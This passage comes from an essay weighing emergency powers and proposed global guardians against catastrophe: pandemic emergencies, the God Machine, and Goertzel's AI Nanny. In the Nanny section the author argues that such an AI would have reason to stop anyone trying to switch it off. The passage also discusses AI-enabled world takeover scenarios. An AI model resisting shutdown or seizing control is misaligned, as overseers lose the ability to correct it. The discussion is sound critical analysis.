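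It is harder to say whether emergencies cause the erosion. Suppose there are 100 democracies, 20 fragile and 80 stable. Each year, 10 per cent of the fragile ones and 1 per cent of the stable ones erode, whether or not they declare an emergency. But a quarter of the fragile democracies declare one, compared with a tenth of the stable ones.

| | Fragile | Stable | Expected to erode | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
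| **Emergency** | 5 | 8 | 0.58 | 4.5% |
| **No emergency** | 15 | 72 | 2.22 | 2.6% |

In this comparison, the rate is 75 per cent higher among the democracies with an emergency, even though the emergencies did no harm. The researchers' comparison is better because it allowed for other factors, such as economic development and inequality. But they could not directly observe whether a leader already planned to dismantle democracy. They describe emergencies as a possible symptom of decline that may also speed it up, which seems fair.

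Turkey is an example of both. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. The government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Turkish democracy was already in trouble before the coup, but purging so many people would have been much harder under ordinary law.

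Covid-19 reduced the selection problem in comparisons of emergency powers because the same virus threatened every country, but newer and weaker democracies were still more likely to declare an emergency. Research on the effects is divided. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a literature review, cites studies that found the pandemic worsened existing democratic decline in El Salvador and India, and others that found no such effect in the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

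### Which powers ended

Most of the restrictions ended. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired in March 2022. Even China, which had no elections to force a change, abandoned mass lockdowns in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities.

The V-Dem figures end in June 2021, when many countries still had measures with no end date, so they don't show how many of those measures lapsed later. In some places the emergency continued for a different reason. When Hungary's pandemic emergency was about to end in 2022, its government declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine, and then kept extending it.

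El Salvador's courts ruled against President Bukele three times over arbitrary detentions during the pandemic. Bukele defied them, and in May 2021 his allies in the legislature removed the judges. In March 2022, after a wave of gang killings, the government declared a new emergency, which the legislature renewed month after month. The police arrested more than 80,000 people, and Bukele later said about 8,000 innocent people had been released. The murder rate fell sharply, and voters re-elected him by a huge margin in 2024.

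El Salvador is a difficult case for the view that people will always want their freedom back. Many Salvadorans gained a great deal of freedom from the gangs, which had controlled where they could walk and whom they had to pay. But most of the voters who felt safer were not in prison, and the judges who might have released innocent prisoners were already off the bench.

Some officials also used surveillance tools for purposes unrelated to the virus. In 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou gave red health codes, meant for people who might be infected, to more than 1,300 customers of failing banks. Many had planned to protest about their frozen savings, and the red codes stopped them from travelling. The authorities punished the officials after a public outcry.

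More recent research has not settled whether pandemic powers usually lapse. In 2026 the Israel Democracy Institute compared emergencies and democratic decline in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Because the institute chose countries where democracy had declined, its comparison can't show how often emergencies end harmlessly. But it does show that a leader may not need to declare an emergency. In India, the government used presidential orders that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

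### Five tests for emergency powers

International law has rules for when a state may restrict rights in an emergency. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 173 states have ratified, lets states suspend some rights when an emergency "threatens the life of the nation". In 1984 a group of legal experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, to set out how this rule should work in practice. Their Siracusa Principles include five main tests: legality, necessity, proportionality, a time limit and review.

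A permanent guardian could partly meet the test of legality, which requires restrictions to have a clear basis in law that people can look up. A published treaty could define the guardian's powers. But a full list of forbidden experiments would have the same drawback as Ćirković's map of dangerous technologies, so some of the rules would probably have to be secret.

Necessity is a more serious obstacle. The Siracusa Principles require emergency measures to respond to an actual or imminent danger, and states may not impose them "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". A guardian against future inventions would exist to prevent potential dangers. Bostrom would reply that waiting for an imminent threat could be fatal. He may be right, but the experts who wrote the rule had a good reason for it, because a government that wants more power can always imagine a potential danger.

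The proportionality test requires a state to use the least restrictive means that will work. This could stop a guardian from searching homes if a register of laboratory equipment would work just as well. The test would constrain the guardian much less if the more intrusive measure were slightly more effective, because almost any restriction can look proportionate when compared with extinction.

A permanent guardian would, by design, break the rule that emergency powers should have a time limit. Its founders could make its powers expire every five years unless people voted to renew them, but renewal can become a formality. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since it was declared in 1979. The founders would also have to decide what happens if the vote is tied or never takes place. If the powers lapsed, a small group could leave everyone unprotected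 by blocking the vote, but if the powers continued, the time limit would do very little to restrict the guardian.

Courts and legislatures could in principle review a guardian regularly, and the pandemic suggests that such review is worthwhile. But reviewers make mistakes. *COVID-19 and democratic resilience* notes that some courts forced governments to withdraw quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus. Countries could recover from those mistakes, but they might not recover from a ruling that let a black ball through. Reviewers of a guardian would also lack the evidence that judges had in 2020. After thirty years without a catastrophe, they could not easily tell whether the guardian had prevented one or there had never been any danger.

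States that suspend rights under the covenant must also notify the United Nations. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) found that states where democracy was declining were more likely to send these notices, but that the notices had a mitigating effect once sent. A world guardian would have no higher body to notify.

### Why a world guardian would be harder to remove

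In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined what could make a dictatorship last. He argued that the main weaknesses of past totalitarian regimes were that they had to compete with freer countries and that their leaders eventually died.

East Germans could watch West German television and see how much better life was across the border. During the pandemic, people in a country with harsh rules could point to a neighbour managing without such rules. A world government, like Bostrom's singleton, would have no neighbours to compare it with, so it could survive even if it were poor and inefficient.

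A leader's death gives a regime a chance to change direction. Stalin's successors released many political prisoners, and Mao's opened up China's economy. Caplan worried that longer lifespans or better ways of testing loyalty could make such changes rarer. An AI guardian might have no successor, since its operators could copy it and check each copy for changes.

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and enough members got inside to vote against martial law, which ended within hours. Replacing the soldiers with machines that obeyed every order would have removed that safeguard. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI surveillance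 is already giving states more power over their citizens.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn of the same danger, a human takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI, and treat the lock-in of values as a further problem. They want countries to limit concentrated power beforehand, partly because AI could make events move far faster than institutions normally work. They suggest, among other things, spreading data centres and the computer chip supply chain across several democracies. That would preserve some of the outside competition that Caplan thought important, but it would also make it harder for a single guardian to control everyone.

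Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. These numbers are guesses, but they matter for the earlier calculation of the risk of tyranny against the risk of catastrophe. If Caplan is roughly right, uniting the world to prevent a catastrophe would greatly increase the chance of long-lasting tyranny.

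### Would it really last for ever?

Having no foreign enemies might not make a world government's rulers much safer, because they would still face ambitious generals and ministers. Every past empire has ended, and most dictators fall to people inside their own regime. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them, and foreign intervention only about one in twenty.

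A regime also needs a very low risk of collapse to survive for very long. If it had a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting that long, its annual risk would have to be below 0.07 per cent. No large state has shown that it can keep its risk that low for a thousand years.

The historical record may be a poor guide, because no past ruler had police who never disobeyed or an adviser who never died. Automated enforcers could also make tyranny less likely. If designed to refuse unlawful orders, they might resist a coup more reliably than frightened young soldiers. Much would depend on who defined an unlawful order and whether anyone could change the definition later.

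If a guardian did not last, the dangerous technology would outlive it, and people might have neglected other defences because they expected the guardian to protect them. But whatever makes a guardian dependable also tends to make it harder to remove if it turns against people.

One way to ease this conflict is to keep the institution but let people replace those who run it, as voters can change a government without abolishing the police. South Korea did something similar after its six hours of martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, the country elected a new president, and the army obeyed.

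## The God Machine and the freedom to do wrong

In December 2024, South Korean soldiers held back because they could still decide for themselves what to do. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have imagined a guardian that would intervene in such decisions directly. Their "God Machine" is a computer that reads everyone's intentions and changes those of anyone about to do something gravely wrong.

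*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012) introduced the God Machine. Vagena (2018) translated the paper into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. Its story is set in 2050, when scientists have learned to alter the genes of human embryos so that a worldwide network can read and control individual neurons from outside. The network feeds the God Machine, which keeps teaching and improving itself. It monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

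The God Machine ignores minor lies and infidelity. It acts only when someone would otherwise do more than a certain amount of harm to a sentient being (any creature that can feel). If a man intends to murder an innocent person and is certain to go through with it, the machine intervenes and he "changes his mind", so murders of innocent people stop. Bostrom's freedom tag, by contrast, monitors only outward behaviour and still needs officers to stop people.

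Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, doubt that anyone will build such a machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use the idea to ask whether people have any good reason to dislike it as much as they do.

### Unfit for the future

The thought experiment supports a larger argument in Savulescu and Persson's book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). *Moral Enhancement*, an article drawn from the book, begins with evolution. For most of history, people lived in groups of no more than about 150, and they came to care about family and friends, mistrust strangers, and think mainly about the near future. People also feel less responsible for harm when many others help cause it. These habits were good enough when people could hurt only their neighbours, but people can now change the climate and fight nuclear wars.

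Savulescu and Persson doubt that democracy can make up for these weaknesses, because voters would have to make sacrifices for people who are not yet born. Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal to the "jury theorem". If 10,000 people vote independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a bias towards the present cuts each voter's chance to 49 per cent, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

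The book's remedies are more surveillance and the moral improvement of people. It denies that there is a moral right to privacy, which removes one objection to states watching for terrorists. It also calls for research into "moral bioenhancement", meaning drugs, genetic changes or devices that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 the two philosophers had written that such enhancement should be compulsory if it was safe and effective. Critics replied that this would destroy freedom, and the God Machine is an extreme test of that reply. If people would still have plenty of freedom when they could not commit murder, a drug that made them kinder should be much less worrying.

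The machine is not well suited to the book's two main threats, climate change and war. A commuter who fills up a car intends nothing gravely wrong, so the machine would let billions of commuters carry on. A president who orders a nuclear strike may sincerely believe it is self-defence, so the machine might not stop the strike. The machine is best suited to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation on purpose.

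The drugs have the opposite weakness, since they would probably leave a few would-be destroyers unchanged, and one might be enough. The philosopher John Harris has made this objection for years. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) accuses Persson and Savulescu of contradicting themselves by talking sometimes of motivating people to be good and sometimes of making sure they cannot be bad. They don't contradict themselves, because they recommend the drugs and only imagine the machine. But their original argument was about a danger that a single person could cause, and better motivation for most people doesn't remove it.

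### The argument for the machine

Savulescu and Persson's defence can be set out in four premises:

1. The machine takes away only the ability to do gravely immoral things and leaves every other choice open.
2. People who never set out to do such things decide as freely as they would without the machine.
3. The freedom to do such things is worth far less than the harm to the victims.
4. It is right to take away a freedom if doing so prevents harm to others that is much worse than the loss.

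They conclude that the machine's interference would be justified. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of this debate, quotes their argument that the law already forbids serious crime, so any further loss of freedom would be "outweighed by the fact that there are no victims".

The fourth premise resembles Mill's harm principle, but it is broader. Mill's principle covers when society may use power over someone, but it does not make every kind of power acceptable once there is a good enough reason. Most people think a state may lock up a murderer, but many would object if it rewrote the murderer's personality.

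### The freedom to fall

*Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) bases an objection on a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that the ability to stay good is morally worthless without the freedom to do wrong. In his view, being good means choosing for a reason not to do evil, so someone who merely happens to do no evil is not being good. He thinks education and general improvements in reasoning are much more promising than attempts to alter moral emotions.

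Thomas Douglas replies in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that Milton's line is plainly false if it means that people are already good enough. If it means only that they have the capacity to be good, it gives no reason against helping them to use that capacity. This is a fair defence of drugs that reduce temptation, but a weak one of the God Machine, which leaves people as tempted as before and intervenes when they give in.

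Persson and Savulescu defend the machine with a case based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In it, a woman weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have forced her to make that decision if she had been about to choose wrongly, but it never acted. She could not have decided otherwise, yet she seems to deserve as much praise as anyone else. They argue that, similarly, someone who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked stays there freely.

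Harris answers with other freedoms that people could lose without noticing. In his examples, an official secretly cancels a man's passport, but the man never tries to travel. A seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case she needs it, and the God Machine replaces the pills with sugar. The machine deletes Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, and he dies before he next needs it. Harris thinks it would be absurd to say that none of them had lost anything.

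The dispute is partly about two meanings of "free". John Locke, who first used the example of the locked room, held that the man inside stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Whether someone deserves praise depends on why they acted, and here Frankfurt's case is convincing. How many options they have is a separate question. On Berlin's account of negative liberty, losing an option makes a person less free even if they never try to use it. The second premise is therefore plausible as a claim about praise but false as a claim about negative liberty.

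That does not defeat the argument, because Harris's examples all involve options worth having. Losing the ability to torture a child is not much like losing the ability to speak Italian. His examples show that the machine would take something from everybody, but not that it would take anything valuable.

Frankfurt's case also depends on the woman not knowing about the mechanism. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, points out that people in the story know what the machine does. He argues that they seem unable to praise themselves or anyone else for not committing terrible crimes. This matters little for people who never think about murder, since they deserve no special credit for that in any world. But suppose a man is about to poison his brother and then relents. Neither he nor his brother can tell whether he changed his own mind or the machine changed it.

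### What the freedom to do wrong is worth

Harris objects that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion. On the worst acts, they cite Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes parents torturing their small daughter and asks why anyone should need to know good and evil if that knowledge requires such suffering.

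In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) suggests that a sympathetic, Aristotelian reading of Harris's "freedom to fall" may help the case against the God Machine, but that its defenders must still explain why this freedom matters more than people behaving morally.

The philosopher John Danaher calls moral freedom an "axiological catalyst", meaning that it makes good acts better and bad acts worse, though he thinks it is probably not good in itself. A gift is worth more if the giver could have kept the money, and a killing is worse if the killer chose it freely. On this view, the freedom to murder has no value when someone uses it to murder. Any value it has comes from what it adds to the billions of decisions not to murder.

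By a rough calculation, the freedom to murder should be kept only if it is worth more than about 20 hours of life a year to the average person. The United Nations estimated that there were about 458,000 homicides in 2021, or one for every 17,000 or so people. If each victim lost 40 years of life, the loss comes to about 20 hours for every person on Earth. If the machine also removed a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of human extinction, the freedom would have to be worth more than about 15 days a year.

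Very few people would accept that to remain able to commit murder, so the third premise looks strong. The first is more doubtful, because the machine may take away much more than the ability to do terrible things.

### Three ways to stop a pathogen

Nina, a laboratory technician, has grown a virus that could kill a billion people, and she plans to release it tonight. The police could arrest her, and a court could send her to prison. The laboratory could have a door that opens only when two staff members unlock it together. The God Machine could change her mind as she reaches for the vial.

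| | Prison | Locked door | God Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What Nina can still do** | Very little | Anything that doesn't require the virus | Anything that isn't gravely wrong |
| **Does she still intend to release it?** | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| **Does she know what stopped her?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Can she challenge it?** | Yes, in court | Yes, by complaining | No |
| **Who else does it affect?** | Anyone jailed by mistake | Her colleagues | Everyone |

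Prison closes far more of Nina's options than the door or the machine does, and the machine closes only slightly more than the door. But the door does not interfere with her reasoning. She can be furious about it, tell people why she thinks humanity deserves to die, and perhaps hear an argument that changes her mind. The machine gives her a decision that she did not reach but believes is her own.

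The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, explains this difference by comparing moral education with biological manipulation. A teacher who tries to persuade a student gives reasons, and the student can reply and may even convince the teacher. Someone who alters the student's brain treats the student as an object to adjust. Sparrow thinks the manipulation reduces the student's freedom even if both methods produce the same change in the brain.

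So prison limits Nina's actions more than the machine does, but leaves her more control over her decisions. There is no obvious way to weigh these losses against each other. If a judge let her choose between thirty years in a cell and the removal of one murderous intention, she might sensibly choose the removal. Sparrow accepts that people can sometimes increase their autonomy by using drugs to control their own behaviour, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. But Nina would be choosing under pressure, and with the God Machine she would have no choice at all.

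The God Machine's false alarms might do much less harm than those of mass detention. Mass detention would imprison an innocent person, while the machine might remove no more than a passing thought. However, an innocent prisoner can protest, and a court may discover the mistake, whereas someone whose mind the machine has changed by mistake doesn't know there is anything to protest about.

The God Machine would also have to read every mind on Earth to find Nina. Persson and Savulescu answer that nobody accuses an all-knowing God of violating privacy. But believers usually think God is perfectly good, and governments can't use God's knowledge to identify dissidents.

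The locked door is the best of the three when it works, because it stops Nina with little burden on anyone else and without anyone having to judge her character. It fails if she can grow the virus in her kitchen, and Bostrom worries about a world where people can do that kind of thing.

### Would one small change be enough?

Young also asks whether the machine makes sense, given how philosophers normally understand beliefs, desires and intentions. On many accounts, people can intend only what they think they have some chance of doing. Nina can't intend to jump to the Moon, for example, even if she wishes she could. If she knows that the machine makes mass murder impossible, she may be unable to form the intention that the machine is supposed to detect.

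This problem is probably not fatal. Nina might believe that the machine is faulty, in which case she could form the intention and the machine could remove it. The machine could also prevent much wrongdoing simply because people know it exists, like Hobbes's sovereign.

It is harder to say exactly what the machine should change. Nina has been planning for two years because she hates humanity. If the machine removes only tonight's decision, she will still have the hatred and the virus, and will probably make the same decision tomorrow. Persson and Savulescu suggest that the machine could make people forget the whole thing. But Nina would then find a strange virus in the freezer and notes about it in her own handwriting. To stop her from starting again, the machine might have to remove two years of memories and the beliefs that led to the plan.

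Preventing a punch thrown in anger would need a much smaller correction than preventing a plot that threatens civilisation, which is likely to take long preparation and to grow out of a person's deepest convictions. The machine could not stop such a plot by taking away just one choice and leaving the rest of the person untouched, which the first premise requires.

### Who decides what is gravely wrong

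Sparrow's main objection is political. A machine that can stop a murder by changing someone's motives could change any other motive too, so he argues that it dominates people in Pettit's sense even when it does nothing. He also asks who would decide what counts as moral. A programme with majority support would impose the majority's view on everyone else. But because the case for enhancement begins with the moral failings of ordinary people, he also sees a danger that a minority would impose its view on the majority.

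The 2012 story contains an example of the difficulty. The machine's threshold covers harm to any sentient being, so it might stop people from working in slaughterhouses. Many people would welcome that, but many more would be astonished. People disagree just as deeply about abortion and assisted dying.

Harris asked how anyone would regulate or review the machine. Persson and Savulescu replied that an elected assembly could do so regularly and could decide borderline cases. But some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, would stay on a black list for ever, and others would stay permanently on a white list of permitted acts. If members of the assembly were about to move something off either list, the machine would change their minds. Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but they say that democracy can go wrong, since Germans elected Hitler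 in 1933. (In fact, President Hindenburg appointed Hitler as chancellor, and the Nazis never won a majority in a free election. Democracies do make terrible mistakes, though.)

Permanent lists are a form of lock-in. The white list of permitted acts is more worrying than a permanent ban on torture, which may sound harmless. If the United States Congress had written a white list in 1850, it might have included owning slaves, and the machine would have stopped every later Congress from abolishing slavery. Whoever wrote the first list would have the final say, because later voters could not keep the desire to overrule it for long enough to try.

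The machine might also misunderstand its task. Harris imagines it deciding that eyes and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and so arranging for all future children to be born without either. This is far-fetched, but a computer that keeps improving itself could go wrong in less obvious ways. The assembly would have to check the God Machine even though the machine could edit its members' minds. During the pandemic, judges and journalists could expose abuses because governments could not change what these people remembered.

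Another problem is how to get started. Savulescu and Persson acknowledge that the people who developed moral enhancement would need it themselves. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), asks where such a project could begin if people are as bad as proponents of enhancement suppose. Sparrow says the technology is too dangerous to try without educated citizens who respect each other's rights, and probably unnecessary with them.

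The first half of the dilemma is convincing, because a government would find it much easier to make people docile than to make them good. The second half is less convincing, because a fair and well-governed country could still contain one person like Nina. Sparrow wants to reduce inequality and change the institutions that reward selfishness, which could help a great deal with war and climate change but would not rule out such a person.

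## The AI Nanny and the problem of paternalism

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a guardian that would protect people by controlling what they could build, rather than by altering their minds as the God Machine would. Goertzel expected technology to lead to a "Singularity", in which AI far more intelligent than people would transform the world, and he thought nobody knew how to make sure it turned out well. He suggested first building a less powerful AI to hold back dangerous technology while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted.

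Ben Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. The comparison makes the guardian sound temporary, but it also puts every adult in the position of a child, which is what opponents of paternalism object to.

### A guardian with a deadline

The Nanny would be more intelligent than people by roughly as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, and it would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. Its programmers would give it goals along these lines:

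1. Do not change these goals.
2. Do not rapidly change your own intelligence.
3. Hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. Help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, housing and computers.
5. Prevent technologies that would threaten your ability to pursue your other goals.
6. Avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
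7. Keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that you have misunderstood your goals.

The third goal passes control to another AI rather than back to people, who would presumably have designed that AI by then. Goertzel expected the Nanny to spot any dangerous rival as easily as a clever person could supervise a room full of chimpanzees. At the handover, however, the Nanny would have to judge an AI more intelligent than itself.

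Under the sixth goal, only a strong majority can block the Nanny's actions, and no majority of any size can give it orders. If "strong" means two-thirds, the Nanny could do something that 60 per cent of people opposed. The goal might require the Nanny to step down if nearly everyone wanted it gone, but only if staying in power counts as an action.

Goertzel argues for the Nanny from five premises:

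1. Nobody can realistically halt the progress of technology.
2. Progress lets people do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor the dangers themselves.
4. A Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technologies would be undesirable.

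The last premise is the reason for the deadline. But Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever, so a deadline protects people only if the builders choose to include it. Even then, Goertzel suggests that people could relaunch the Nanny for another couple of hundred years if they had not solved the hard problems in time.

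He has serious doubts about his own idea. He says a large part of his personality rebels against it, and he agrees with critics who call it "odious", though he says the same of government. He answers only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

That is honest, but it concedes the most important objection, which is that launching the Nanny could be one of the irreversible mistakes it is meant to prevent.

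Goertzel has a better answer to the worry that the Nanny would become a tyrant. He says power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that it need not corrupt every intelligent system. That may be true, but the Nanny would not need to be greedy to hold on to power. Someone trying to switch it off would threaten its other goals as much as a rival AI would, so it would have a reason to stop that person too.

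### Whether a Nanny is easier to build

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected to the fourth premise. They argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly AI", an AI that keeps acting in humanity's interest even as it makes itself far more intelligent.

Goertzel finds it implausible that a Nanny would be as hard to build as an AI that redesigns itself. The Nanny's programmers would not have to work out how to keep its goals the same through thousands of redesigns, which removes one very hard problem. But they would still have to give it the right goals to start with, and some of the goals on the list are hard to define. To prevent only *involuntary* deaths, the Nanny would need to tell whether a sick person's wish to die is voluntary. To avoid what a strong majority *would* oppose, it would need to predict the opinions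 of billions of people about events they know nothing about.

Goertzel also assumed that programmers would write an AI's goals into it explicitly. He accepted that this could be much harder if they did not understand well how the AI worked. The most capable AIs in 2026 are neural networks that learn from data, and their developers understand them only in part. This makes his fourth premise less convincing now than it was in 2011.

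In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin accepts that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back the problems it was meant to avoid. He describes a simpler system made from narrow AI, programs that are very good at particular tasks such as breaking codes or finding patterns in surveillance data. Such an "AI Police" would find and stop anyone doing unauthorised research on superintelligence.

Someone would have to impose this system on the world. Turchin thinks the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would be the most likely to do so. It would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other countries, take over the world, monitor every possible source of global danger, and then ban advanced AI research or let it continue slowly.

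Turchin says he is not recommending this plan, which he thinks could be dangerous and immoral. A country that overestimated its advantage could start a world war, and a successful takeover could produce a totalitarian or thoroughly corrupt world government. He would much prefer countries to set up a committee on global risks through the United Nations, though he thinks the committee would still need an AI Police.

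This version is probably easier to build than Goertzel's, but it gives the power back to humans, so Goertzel's answer about corruption no longer applies. It also depended on narrow AI advancing faster than general AI. General-purpose models can now do much of what Turchin wanted narrow programs to do, so his plan may no longer be a way to act before general AI arrives. Turchin's other variant, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, would use a computer copy of a human mind on the ground that it would be more like us, but it might also share the human love of power.

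A 2024 proposal for a "Guardian AI" goes much further than either. It argues that because one existential catastrophe would be final, humanity must eliminate every such risk completely and in advance, whatever the economic, political or moral cost. A superintelligent guardian would do this and would permanently limit the intelligence of every other AI and living being, including humans.

Taken literally, a rule against any existential risk would forbid the guardian too, since a superintelligent AI with slightly wrong goals would be such a risk. Supporters could instead ask the guardian to minimize total risk. But if safety outweighs everything else, the guardian could lock everyone up to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

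### Mill's reasons when one mistake ends everything

Like Hobbes's sovereign, Goertzel's Nanny would mainly protect people from each other, which is not paternalism. Sometimes it would also help people get what they already wanted. For example, workers may all want a shorter working day, but none can afford to go home early while the others keep working. In an essay on paternalism from the early 1970s, Gerald Dworkin follows Mill in arguing that a law limiting everyone's hours can put the workers' own judgement into effect. A Nanny could do the same for companies that all wanted to end a dangerous race but would not stop alone.

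The charge of paternalism concerns people who would rather take the risk. Dworkin sets out Mill's reasons for leaving such people alone when they endanger only themselves. Some of those reasons hold up better than others when one mistake could cause an existential catastrophe.

Mill thinks that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. This is a good reason to let people choose their own careers, but a much weaker reason to let them judge whether a new AI will kill them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, lists five things that make a risk more or less reasonable: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how likely the hoped-for benefit is, how much that benefit matters to the person, and whether there is a safer way to get it. A well-informed Nanny might judge most of these better than the person could,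 but it would have to ask the person how much the benefit mattered.

Mill made an exception for irrevocable decisions about the distant future. He thought people's judgement of their own interests deserved trust when it came from experience, and much less when they had to decide before having any. Nobody has experienced extinction or life under a Nanny, so his exception applies to people voting to launch a Nanny as well as to people deciding which extinction risks to accept.

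Mill thought the strongest argument against the public interfering in private life was that it would probably interfere "wrongly and in the wrong place". A Nanny could make many such mistakes and still be worth having. Suppose it bans 1,000 inventions, of which one would have killed all 8 billion people on Earth and the other 999 were harmless. The Nanny is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time, but it still saves more lives than its bans lose, unless the harmless inventions would have saved more than about 8 million lives each on average. That is a high average, though some vaccines have saved more.

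When people decide for themselves whether to smoke, each mistake mainly harms the person who makes it, while a mistaken government can harm everyone at once. Private decisions lose this advantage when the risk is existential, because one person's mistake can also harm everyone.

Finally, Mill values choice for its own sake. He says that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself. Dworkin thinks this explains why Mill rules out paternalism completely, since Mill's other reasons show only that it usually does more harm than good.

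The prospect of extinction does not directly weaken this reason, because a fatal choice can still be a person's own, but such a choice also ends every later one. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up all their future liberty in a single act. Dworkin draws from this example the narrow principle that paternalism can be right when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person it restricts.

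A Nanny that kept people alive to make further choices would seem to fit that principle. But launching it is also a single act that gives up future liberty. The Nanny would leave people far freer than slaves, but would bind about seven generations who had not agreed to it.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Mill says that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. This does not really infringe his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and he does not want to fall into the river. But if there is "only a danger of mischief" and not a certainty, others should only warn him, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough.

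Soft paternalism extends this idea to other choices that are not fully voluntary, perhaps because the person is misinformed, drunk, very upset or under pressure. Feinberg would let the state stop people from harming themselves in such cases, or hold them long enough to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism would sometimes justify stopping the man at the bridge even if he were calm, knew about the danger and still wanted to cross.

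Feinberg illustrates the difference with a patient, Mr Roe, who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe wrongly believes it is safe, the state may protect him from his ignorance. If he says he *wants* to harm himself, this is so odd that the state may presume something is wrong, but he should have a chance to convince an impartial panel otherwise. In the hardest case, Roe knows the danger and thinks the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg would generally let him have the drug, partly because a government that could overrule people's considered values would inevitably misuse that power.

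That part of the argument would not apply to a Nanny that never misused its power, but Feinberg's other point still would: it is up to Roe to judge what makes his life worthwhile.

Deciding how voluntary a choice must be is harder. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that for Feinberg the standard rises with the size and permanence of the possible harm. It is sensible to check more carefully that a choice is voluntary before an amputation than before a haircut. But if the harm is extinction, a Nanny could set the standard so high that no human choice would meet it. Its soft paternalism would then be hard paternalism in practice. To prevent this, someone who disagrees with the Nanny would have to be able to meet the standard.

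Arneson defends hard paternalism. He thinks it fanatical to rule it out in every case, because sometimes the good at stake is enormous and the loss of freedom is tiny. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts is paternalistic, but it is nothing like a theocracy that dictates every important decision in life. His argument seems right about seat belts, but whether it supports the AI Nanny depends on how much freedom people would lose under the Nanny, and some would lose more than others.

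### Agreeing in advance

Dworkin looks for a middle position based on consent. Because Odysseus had ordered his crew to ignore him if he begged to be untied from the mast while the Sirens sang, they could refuse without wronging him. In the same way, Bob could refuse Andrea the key to her alcohol cupboard.

Most people have given no such order, but Dworkin suggests that rational people would still accept some paternalism as a kind of insurance, because they know they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or upset. They would particularly want protection from decisions that are "far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible".

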